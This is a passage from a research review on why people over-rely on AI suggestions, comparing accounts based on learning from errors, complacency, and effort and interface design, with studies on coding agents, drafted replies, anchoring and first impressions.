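Interviews with long-term users of one AI system suggest that people can come to trust a system more and still judge its output. For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Patricia Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who worked with an AI planning system, some of them since its introduction. The experts trusted it more over time, even though they could point out its flaws. Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted their trust, because it behaved inconsistently and became harder to understand and control. They also overrode correct plans to protect their colleagues' well-being.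 This would count as under-reliance under the usual formula, but it shows that experienced users were still judging the output. The study relied on people's own descriptions of their trust, so it doesn't establish how many of the system's mistakes they missed.

In a much smaller study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, and its average reliability rating rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. Hümmer and colleagues also gave participants mathematical problems and asked those who used ChatGPT whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it. They report that belief in the solutions stayed high while confidence in being able to prove them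 declined on the harder problems.

These participants doubted that they could check at all, which is a different problem from complacency, where users could check but don't bother. The study relied on self-reports and never tested participants' ability to find errors. Its sample also changed between waves as people dropped out and others joined. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third. Eight people in the first wave used AI weekly and nobody in the third did. The weekly users may have become daily users or stopped answering the survey.

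Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* avoided a changing sample by following the same 992 people through five daily conversations about relationships. Their views of the AI's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated exposure than on whether the model was personalised. The study tested over-reliance, using impossible paperclip suggestions, only after the last conversation, so it can't show whether over-reliance rose over the five days.

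Surveys of the general public link heavier use with less checking. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,500 consumers in the United States and Britain. F-Secure sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people can't protect themselves. By its measure, 44% of weekly users accept chatbot answers readily, compared with 57% of daily users and 58% of those who use them several times a day. Acceptance varied more with the variety of use than with frequency, from 29% among people who kept AI to low-stakes tasks to 60% among those who used it for many kinds of task.

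F-Secure acknowledges that people who never checked much may have felt comfortable using AI for more things, so the causation could run in either direction. Frequent use also doesn't imply long experience, because someone can use a chatbot ten times a day in their first week. What people say about checking also depends on the question. In the same month, Traficom's *Artificial intelligence is becoming more common in everyday life* (2026), a survey commissioned by a Finnish government agency, found that consumers treat AI's information with caution and check it against other sources. Among F-Secure's respondents, about 90% said that checking was mainly their own responsibility, but 70% checked only sometimes, rarely or never.

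### Better tools and better requests

Users can accept more suggestions without becoming less careful, most simply because the tool has improved. Anthropic found that, among its own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, so the drop in interventions doesn't by itself show that they had become complacent.

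The same problem affects the Copilot figures. Dohmke and colleagues checked that the rise held with individual fixed effects, which compare each developer only with their own earlier record. This is good evidence that individuals changed, and that the rise was not only due to changes in who kept using Copilot. But the product was also older by each developer's sixth month, and the checks they list do not separate the effect of a developer's experience from the effect of changes to the product. They attribute the growth partly to product improvements.

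Users may also learn what to ask for. Suppose a code assistant is right on 90% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones, and a programmer catches every error. If half of the requests are easy, the programmer accepts 60% of the suggestions. After a few months, they know what the assistant is good at and 80% of their requests are easy, so they accept 78%. Their acceptance rate has risen even though they check as carefully as before and over-reliance is still zero.

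Professional programmers seem to sort tasks in this way. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers considered agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones. They planned the work before handing it over and validated all of the agent's output. This conflicts with the account of complacent experts who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests, perhaps because the two groups differ or because developers overstate how thorough they are. Programmers have less chance to sort tasks when completions appear without a request, though they can still learn where in a file completions tend to be good.

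### When the doubtful leave

An average can also rise because of who stops using the tool. Imagine 100 users who all see the same number of suggestions. Fifty of them accept 20% and the other fifty accept 40%, so the average is 30%. Then 30 of the more sceptical users quit:

| | Accept 20% | Accept 40% | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 users | 50 users | 30% |
| After 30 quit | 20 users | 50 users | 34% |

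Nobody has changed their behaviour, but a chart of acceptance by month would show a steady climb that looks like growing trust. Even if every sceptic left, the average could not go above 40%, the rate at which the most accepting users started, so any rise beyond that must have another cause.

Departures on this scale do happen. *GHAgentCI* (2026) tracked software projects on GitHub that had set up coding agents to run automatically. An estimated 10% had removed them within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. These are decisions by projects rather than individual users, and some came in batches. For instance, 32 related projects for the R programming language stopped on the same day in September 2026, which looks more like a shared policy than each project losing trust in the agents separately. At the company in *Intuition to Evidence*, the share of engineers actively using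 the tool peaked at 83% and later settled around 60%.

In Microsoft's rollout of coding agents in early 2026, the engineers who stayed with the tool differed from those who left. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, analysed usage records for tens of thousands of the company's engineers. They counted engineers as retained if they used Copilot CLI, an agent operated by typing commands, on at least five of the first 14 days. Engineers who had been submitting two or more code changes a week had 31% higher odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving) than those who had submitted none. Engineers who had already used the older version of Copilot in their code editor had higher odds of trying the new tool, but 12 to 15% lower odds of staying with it.

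Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to fall back on, which would explain why they left. The study offers no direct evidence that doubters were the ones who quit, but it does show that the make-up of a group of users can change within two weeks in ways that bear on how they work. The make-up can also shift in the other direction, as a tool spreads from keen early adopters to people with less interest in it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call this "compositional drift", and it pulls averages down. An organisation's acceptance rate could therefore stay flat even as individual users grow less careful, because cautious newcomers keep lowering the average.

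The Claude Code figures are especially prone to this problem. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, which few people do. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, 40% of the users who get that far auto-approve. That would reproduce the reported doubling without anyone changing their settings. Some people surely did change them, since manual approval was the default at the time, but the chart doesn't show how many.

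### What the rise in interruptions implies

Interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns as users gain experience. This is evidence against the simplest version of the complacency account, in which experienced users stop paying attention and so should interrupt the agent less. Anthropic interprets the rise as a sign of active monitoring. But users who approve each action in advance can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while users on auto-approval can only interrupt. More auto-approval should therefore produce more interruptions even if nobody becomes more watchful.

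This effect could account for the whole rise. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions with auto-approval, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. The overall rate is then 5% when 20% of sessions are auto-approved and 9% when 40% are. These rates are invented to fit the rise, but Anthropic could test the idea by comparing new and experienced users within auto-approved sessions. If experienced users interrupt less in those sessions, they are watching less closely.

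Many interruptions also aren't about catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, new users interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 1.6 of every 100 turns, and experienced users in about 2.9.

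Over-reliance could rise even if users really do correct the agent more often because, as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may give it harder work. If 10 turns in 100 go wrong and the user stops five of them, over-reliance is 50%. If the user moves on to tasks where 30 turns in 100 go wrong and stops nine of them, interruptions almost double, but over-reliance rises to 70%.

The first account, in which people start out too trusting and learn from errors, can explain the interruptions more easily than the auto-approvals. Users who have seen the agent fail should know better when to step in, but they should also be less willing to approve everything in advance, unless the agent turned out better than they expected. Both accounts rest on the assumption that a change in approval reflects a change in trust, but a programmer who is tired of pressing "yes" dozens of times a day may switch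 the prompts off without trusting the agent any more than before.

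## The view that effort and interface, not trust, decide what is accepted

The programmer who switches off tedious permission prompts is a typical example of the third account of early over-reliance. In this account, people do whatever takes the least effort at that moment, which is usually to accept the suggestion already on the screen, and their opinion of the system and how long they have used it matter little.

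In the example of the reply about home internet, the draft appears before the person in human resources has thought about the question, so they have no answer of their own to compare it with. Sending it takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the policy, reading it and writing something else. Someone with forty messages waiting will send the draft unless it looks wrong, however long they have used the tool.

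According to this account, people accept suggestions to save work. Seeing a suggestion first is also said to change what looks right, even to someone willing to do the work.

### The pull of an early answer

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to stay close to the first figure or answer a person sees. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a number either before or after reading background information, then estimated a quantity. Those who saw the number first moved about 51% of the way from it to the true value, and those who saw it later moved 68%. A code completion or a drafted reply also comes first, though the numbers in the experiment were not AI suggestions. Similarly, when the contrast detector's verdict came before their own answer, the students in Dzindolet's study over-relied on it more than they under-relied on it.

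Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring in 28 pathology staff, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. Their new answers were close to a weighted average of their own earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44).

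Averaging is sensible if both estimates are about equally good, and the AI did improve accuracy overall. But in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), people moved from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, the AI's estimate was on the correct side and people moved there from the wrong side. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts at a hard visual estimate.

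Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, which raised the weight staff gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. The countdown left them less time to think but gave them no reason to trust the AI more, so this result favours the effort-and-interface account over the other two.

### Separating skill from readiness to accept

A suggestion could change how well people tell right from wrong, or how readily they say yes. Signal detection theory measures these separately. Suppose a person judges whether each suggestion is right. The hit rate *H* is the share of right suggestions they accept, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong ones, or over-reliance. Sensitivity (*d'*) and criterion (*c*) are then

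$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is 0.84. A person with a *d'* of 0 cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones. A *c* of 0 means they lean neither way, and a negative *c* means they lean towards saying yes.

Imagine two people who each judge 100 right suggestions and 100 wrong ones:

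| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 88% |
| False alarms | 20% | 31% |
| Sensitivity (*d'*) | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0 | −0.34 |
| Total errors | 40 | 43 |

Checkers A and B are almost equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and their overall accuracy is 80% and 78.5%, respectively. But B accepts 31 wrong suggestions and A only 20. If wrong acceptances do more damage than wrong rejections, B is a much worse checker, which would be hard to see from overall accuracy alone.

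Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found shifts of up to this size. They gave 290 British adults word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present among 16 words, some of which were misleading. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, one by itself, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The recommendations were right 70% of the time.

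Neither accuracy nor *d'* differed significantly between the groups. Compared with people working alone, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people who got a bare recommendation, 0.34 lower for those who got one with an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those who got one with the exploration tools. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as people working alone. They took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 seconds for those who got a bare recommendation.

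Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower the amount of evidence people require. But "yes" in their task meant that the theme was present, not that the person accepted the AI's advice. The baseline criterion in their model was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes. If the AI said yes more often than they did, anyone who sometimes followed it would also say yes more often, even if their own standard of evidence hadn't changed. The experiment shows that a recommendation can change which errors people make while their accuracy stays the same, but it is weaker evidence that they became less careful.

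People who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity (*d'*) but a similar criterion, and Benk and Miller infer from this that expertise gives no protection. Their participants, however, were members of the public. Among the pathology staff Rosbach studied, those with more years in the profession relied on the AI less.

### The cost of saying no

A checker's best criterion depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, applies a standard formula to this. In plain words, a person should reject a suggestion when the evidence in front of them is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong suggestion as from a right one, where

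$$\beta = \frac{\text{chance it is right}}{\text{chance it is wrong}} \times \frac{\text{loss from rejecting a right suggestion}}{\text{gain from rejecting a wrong one}}$$

Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, so the first fraction is 4. Rejecting a right suggestion wastes 5 minutes, and catching a wrong one saves 20. Then β is 4 × 5/20 = 1, and the user should reject whenever the evidence points even slightly to an error. Now suppose the software starts requiring 5 minutes of writing for every rejection. The loss rises to 10 minutes, the gain falls to 15, and β becomes 2.7. The user should now accept some suggestions that they would have rejected before, even though they still think the tool is right 80% of the time.

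In this formula, trust affects the first fraction and effort affects the second. The first account, in which people learn from errors, concerns the first fraction. So does the second account, though it also assumes that checking takes effort. The third holds that the second fraction mostly determines which suggestions people accept. In line with this, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that people corrected fewer AI answers when they had to supply the right value themselves.

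The formula also shows why a choice that is reasonable for the user may be bad for everyone else. The person in human resources does the work of rejecting a draft, but the employee suffers most of the harm if the draft wrongly promises to pay for home internet. If the sender gains almost nothing by catching the error, sending nearly every draft is the best policy for them.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

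Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what happens when people can decline to answer, either by writing "I don't know" or by leaving the box blank. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose an AI model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

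In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. People could also choose whether to ask in three later experiments, but in the last experiment the AI's answer appeared without their asking, as an embedded suggestion does. The table shows the share of questions that people declined in the two most comparable experiments. In the versions with money at stake, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

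| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| AI on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| AI shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| AI shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. This comparison is limited, though, because people who could choose asked for advice on about five of the six questions, so nearly everyone saw it in both experiments.

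When the advice appeared automatically and money was at stake, people answered 14% of questions correctly, compared with 27% without AI. At those rates, someone with AI would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 4 cents. Having money at stake still doubled accuracy among people who saw the advice, from 7% to 14%, so some of them could do better when they had a reason to.

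These results support the claim about anchoring more than the claim about effort. Hardly anyone with the AI left the box blank, though that took less work than copying its answer. People in a paid survey may have felt they ought to write something, but those without AI left far more questions unanswered. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average when no money was at stake was 76 out of 100 with AI available and 30 without. People who copied an answer only to save effort would have no reason to feel so sure of it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether the cause was trust in the AI, the greater ease of committing to an answer, or fluent wording that made the answer feel right.

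The questions were also unusual, since most people don't know such details and the AI was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right.

### Accepting code with the Tab key

Code completion is closer to the situation the account describes. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests one line of code whenever a student stops typing, and the student accepts it by pressing Tab. As attention checks, the tool occasionally suggested lines that the researchers had made wrong on purpose, such as one that lowered a counter when the program needed to raise it. A student failed a check by accepting the line without immediately changing it.

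The analysis covered 55 students in a first-year Java course, who had an hour for one programming problem. Students who pressed Tab to accept a larger share of suggestions also failed a larger share of the attention checks (rank correlation 0.73). Some correlation is expected, since a student who accepts everything will accept every planted error. But the result suggests that frequent acceptors were mostly not picking out the good suggestions. In signal detection terms, the students seem to have differed more in criterion (how readily they accepted suggestions) than in sensitivity (how well they told good ones from bad). Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks, but that correlation was weak (−0.26).

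On average, the students accepted 18 suggestions unchanged, accepted and then edited another 18, and ignored 36. This fits an account based on effort, because a programmer can easily ignore a completion by continuing to type. But Hutchison and colleagues report no average failure rate for the checks and did not measure trust, so the results can't show whether the students who pressed Tab most were saving effort or believed the tool was good.

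### Why doctors ignore many drafted replies

Drafted replies to patients are a harder test of this view, because the user is an expert and an error could injure someone. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors sent some AI-drafted messages that contained errors. In *The effect of using a large language model*, replies that doctors wrote without AI averaged 34 words, the AI's drafts averaged 169, and replies written with the drafts' help averaged 160. The similar lengths of the drafts and the assisted replies suggest that doctors kept most of the drafted text. Assessing physicians thought 7.1% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, but the lengths do not show whether doctors kept the harmful parts.

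In real clinics, doctors often ignore AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also describes low use in live trials, and reports that doctors edited nearly every draft they did send. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at one hospital used the draft as a template for 58% of messages, but the extra time they spent reading offset the time they saved writing.

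Using a suggestion on the screen does not always take the least effort. Suppose a doctor types 40 words a minute and reads 240. Writing a 34-word reply takes 51 seconds, and reading a 169-word draft takes 42, so using the draft is slower if checking and editing it take more than 9 seconds. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on 146,000 conversations, which concludes that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

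Effort can explain both why doctors ignore most AI drafts and why students press Tab to accept suggestions. But the explanation predicts nothing if researchers simply assume that whichever option people chose took less effort. They need to measure effort separately, for instance by timing how long people take to write a reply from scratch, and then check whether people accept more suggestions when doing so saves more effort.

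### Evidence that trust still matters

The main objection to this view is that people who trust AI more do accept more of its errors. Shaw and Nave gave 359 people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times higher for people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average than for people with average trust. By a rough calculation, someone with that higher level of trust would follow 93% of wrong answers, and someone one standard deviation below average would follow 53%.

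That is a large difference, but even the less trusting person would follow more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave also measured trust after the problems, so some people may have rated the AI highly because they had just relied on it. Beck and colleagues avoided this by asking about attitudes a week earlier, and those attitudes were still the strongest predictor of who caught the AI's errors.

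Other evidence suggests that trust is less important. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, many people also followed an always-wrong adviser even though they rated it poorly.

These findings can all hold if trust affects who over-relies most and the interface affects how much everyone over-relies. A company could find that its most enthusiastic staff accept twice as many wrong drafts as its sceptics, and that moving the draft out of the reply box halves the number for both groups. The strong version of the account, in which trust plays no part, is therefore hard to defend.

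In a later experiment by Shaw and Nave, people were far more likely to override wrong advice when they received both money for accuracy and immediate feedback on each answer, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Money gives people a reason to make more effort, and feedback gives them a reason to trust the chatbot less, so testing both together can't show which one worked.

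### Predictions for a newly deployed system

Suppose a company introduces the same drafting model in two departments. In the first, the draft is already in the reply box, and in the second, staff have to press a button to see it. The third account predicts that the first department will accept more wrong drafts from the first day and that the gap will remain six months later. On this account, the early period has no special importance, either for a person new to the tool or for an organisation new to it. On the first account, over-reliance should instead fall in both departments wherever staff find out which drafts were wrong, and on the second it should rise.

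The accounts also differ on what happens when the interface changes. If the company lets staff reject a draft with one key and pass the question to a colleague, the third account predicts that over-reliance will fall that day among both newcomers and experienced users. If over-reliance comes mainly from mistaken beliefs about the tool, the change should matter much less, because it gives staff no new information about the model's accuracy.

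The prediction of a level trend has little direct support, because nearly all of these experiments involved only a single session. Benk and Miller compared an earlier and a later stage, and their result goes against the prediction. People who saw recommendations, with or without an explanation, had a lower criterion on the last ten puzzles than on the first ten, while people working alone did not change. Feedback stopped after the first ten puzzles, which complicates the comparison, but the people working alone lost their feedback too. This drop looks more like the second account's decline in checking, although the whole task took only about 35 minutes.

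Checking suggestions can also take more effort while the software stays the same. A manager who sees that drafted replies save time may give each person more messages to answer, which leaves less time to check each one. Over-reliance would then rise over the first months even if trust stayed the same, and on a chart the rise would look the same as one caused by growing complacency. To tell the two causes apart, the company would have to record workload as well as errors, or keep the workload fixed for some of its staff.

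## Whether early errors or early successes shape later reliance

Suppose two people see the same 40 suggestions from a new tool, about half of them wrong. One gets all the wrong ones first, and the other gets them last. The three accounts of early over-reliance differ on how these two people will treat the next suggestion.

In the first account, people learn from the errors they see. Someone who learns by Bayes' rule, and assumes that the tool's accuracy is fixed, ends up with the same estimate in either order, because only the number of errors counts. In the second account, the order matters. A run of successes leads people to stop checking, so they miss the errors that come later, while people who meet errors early keep checking. In the third account, neither the number nor the order of early errors should matter much, because acceptance depends on effort and the interface. ("Early" here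 means the first few suggestions a person sees, usually within one session.)

### Experts and novices looking at insects

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, ran an experiment that closely matches this question. They recruited 116 people and analysed data from 111. Participants each looked at 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, with labels that seemed to come from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong, an accuracy of 47.5%. Half of the participants saw all the right labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first.

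About half of the participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. The rest were mostly computing students who knew little or nothing about insects. Each photograph also had a highlighted area that was supposed to explain the label. An entomologist on the team marked the parts of the animal she would use to identify it, so the highlights probably looked sensible even when the label was wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each label, and after every five labels they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

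Experts who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it when the errors appeared. In written comments at the end, 21 of 28 described this drop. Experts who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust and barely raised it during the 19 correct labels that followed. Of these 27, 8 reported an increase, 11 said they did not trust the system at all, and 5 said their trust had fallen. One of them noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes were "too scandalous".

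The order in which novices saw the system's errors and successes made no significant difference to their trust. They trusted the system and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not recognise its errors. Nourani and colleagues call this over-reliance, but nobody in the experiment had to act on a label, so "overtrust" would be more exact.

The experts' results count against the second account, because the experts still noticed errors after 19 correct labels in a row. However, they had only one task and had to rate every label, whereas complacency mainly affects people doing several tasks at once.

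### Why average trust exaggerates first impressions

Nourani and colleagues also found that the experts' average trust over the eight ratings was significantly higher when the right labels came first. This doesn't show that first impressions last, because the averages would differ even if trust only tracked the share of right labels so far. Trust would then average about 80% with the right labels first and 17% with the wrong ones first, but end at 47.5% in both cases.

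Better evidence comes from the end of the session, when participants estimated the system's accuracy over all 40 labels. Experts who saw the right labels first gave significantly higher estimates than those who saw the wrong ones first, though both groups saw the same labels. But order had no significant effect on responses to a trust questionnaire given at the same point, when experts and novices were analyzed together (p = 0.055).

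The same problem affects the longest experiment on this question. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 people search for housing in three sessions, held two days apart. In each session, participants twice searched 12 homes for the only one that met a list of requirements, and they could press a button to see a system's suggestion. The suggestions within a session were either all correct or all wrong, and participants were randomly assigned to one of the eight possible sequences.

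When only one of the three sessions had good advice, average trust across the sessions was higher if that session came first than if it came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter, but this difference could arise without any lasting impression. If trust simply equaled the share of good sessions so far, it would average 61% when the good session came first and 11% when it came last. Among people who had two good sessions, order made no significant difference to average trust. Those whose bad session came first gained trust after the second session and again after the third, so the bad start did not permanently lower their trust.

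The most recent error may also matter more than the first. In an exploratory analysis, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people who saw the outcome of each prediction generally came to trust an AI more, but that their trust fell on the case right after the AI misled them.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also recorded what people did, which allows a cleaner test of whether order matters. Some participants had one good and one bad session, in either order, before the last one. The table shows, for each of the two searches, how many of those who looked at the system's suggestion in the last session then submitted it.

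| First two sessions | Right advice in the last session | Wrong advice in the last session |
|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 71% and 93% | 7% and 21% |
| Bad, then good | 53% and 72% | 6% and 6% |

People who had a good start accepted more of the correct suggestions, even though their most recent session had been bad. They may also have accepted more of the incorrect ones. Each percentage comes from fewer than twenty people, so this is only weak evidence that a first impression can last for days.

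### Dropping an algorithm after seeing it err

Errors can also affect whether people use a system at all. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this effect. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the role of an admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model, each followed by the true result. Everyone then chose whether their pay would be based on their own next ten forecasts or on the model's.

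People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, though it would have earned them more ($1.78 on average, against $1.38). The same thing happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, where the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in every study that tested this, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

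Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen a record of forecasts with people who hadn't, and never varied the order of the errors. Their studies, often cited as evidence about first impressions, show that seeing errors changes a later choice, but an error on the fifteenth forecast may have reduced reliance as much as one on the first. Participants also made a single choice for all the paid forecasts, which is more like deciding whether to install a tool than deciding whether to accept one drafted reply.

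### Three early errors that made no difference

The largest experiment found no effect of early errors. Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. The other seven were the same for everyone, with four incorrect and three correct.

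The first three figures had no meaningful effect on how people treated the other seven, whether measured by overall accuracy, the number of corrections, the share of wrong figures accepted or the share of right ones rejected. With about 1,400 people in each group, the experiment could probably have detected a difference of about three percentage points in over-reliance.

This result is a problem for the first account as well as the second. The two groups differed in the number of early errors as well as their order, so people who learn from errors should have become more suspicious after three wrong figures. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure separately. The instructions also included one positive and one negative example, so participants probably knew from the start that the AI could be wrong.

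### Effort, pay and attitudes in the same experiment

Beck and colleagues also varied the pay and the effort of correcting a figure. According to the 2025 abstract, having to type in the right value reduced engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions. In the detailed results, however, people who had to type corrections accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). Accuracy did not differ in a regression that adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept suggestions without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

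The abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), still leaves out the drop in needless corrections. Unlike the 2025 abstract, it states that the accuracy of the early suggestions had no meaningful effect.

Half of the participants could also win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference either. The offer was worth about 7.5 pence to a typical participant, on top of £1.95 for doing the task, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of stronger incentives.

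Attitudes to AI mattered more, though only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants (44%) had taken the attitude survey. Participants sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones, and they were more accurate overall. Experimenters cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

The sceptics' higher accuracy may also depend on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose a sceptic is ten percentage points more likely to reject any figure, right or wrong. If four of seven figures are wrong, the sceptic makes on average 0.4 more correct decisions on the wrong figures and 0.3 fewer on the right ones. If only one of the seven is wrong, the sceptic gains 0.1 and loses 0.6. A company with a fairly accurate tool therefore shouldn't expect its sceptics to be its most accurate checkers, though they may still catch the most errors.

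### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The ability to recognise errors probably explains why experts and novices differed in the insect experiment. Both groups saw the same labels, but only the experts reacted to the order. Likewise, in the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's early record changed how people later treated it only if they received ground-truth feedback. But error recognition doesn't fully explain the emissions result. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, and 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Many must have noticed at least one early error, unless the first three tables were unusually hard.

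The order in which users see an AI's strengths and weaknesses can evidently affect their behaviour, at least in some tasks. This is evidence against another possibility, that first impressions affect trust, which Nourani and colleagues measured, but not behaviour such as acceptance, which Beck and colleagues measured. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes a 2021 study by Nourani and others in which users who saw the system's strengths first made significantly more mistakes. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer, but they underestimated the system. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which tested a debugging exercise meant to help people rely on an AI appropriately, warns that showing users an AI's weaknesses may similarly lead to under-reliance.

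The length of the early phase and the strength of prior beliefs are easier to consider together. Suppose a new user expects a tool to be right 80% of the time. A loosely held expectation might carry as much weight as ten suggestions already seen, and a firmly held one as much as a hundred. The table shows the accuracy the user should expect after a run of right or wrong suggestions.

| Weight of the prior belief | 3 right | 3 wrong | 20 right | 20 wrong |
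|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 suggestions | 85% | 62% | 93% | 27% |
| 100 suggestions | 81% | 78% | 83% | 67% |

The number of early suggestions could explain much of the gap between the two experiments. Nourani and colleagues began with 19 right or 21 wrong labels, and Beck and colleagues with only three figures. Three suggestions would hardly sway someone with firm beliefs, but twenty errors in a row probably would. However, the experts' trust in Nourani and colleagues' experiment already differed at the first rating, after only five labels.

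Beliefs about algorithms can also change quickly. In one of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen ten forecasts alongside the true results expected 15. The model actually ranked 6 exactly right, so the second group's overestimate was about 60% smaller. However, that group saw the true result every time, whereas participants in the emissions task had to find the errors themselves.

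The most important difference may be that people could check the AI's figure against the emissions table on the screen, without knowing anything about the AI's record. Someone betting on a statistical forecast can't check it in advance and has to rely mostly on the record. If this difference matters, first impressions should affect behaviour most when users can recognise the early errors but can't check the later suggestions. Researchers could test this with Beck and colleagues' data. Three early errors might have changed how people treated errors that depended on the reporting rules, which most participants missed, even if they didn't change how people treated swapped digits.

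### A more decisive experiment

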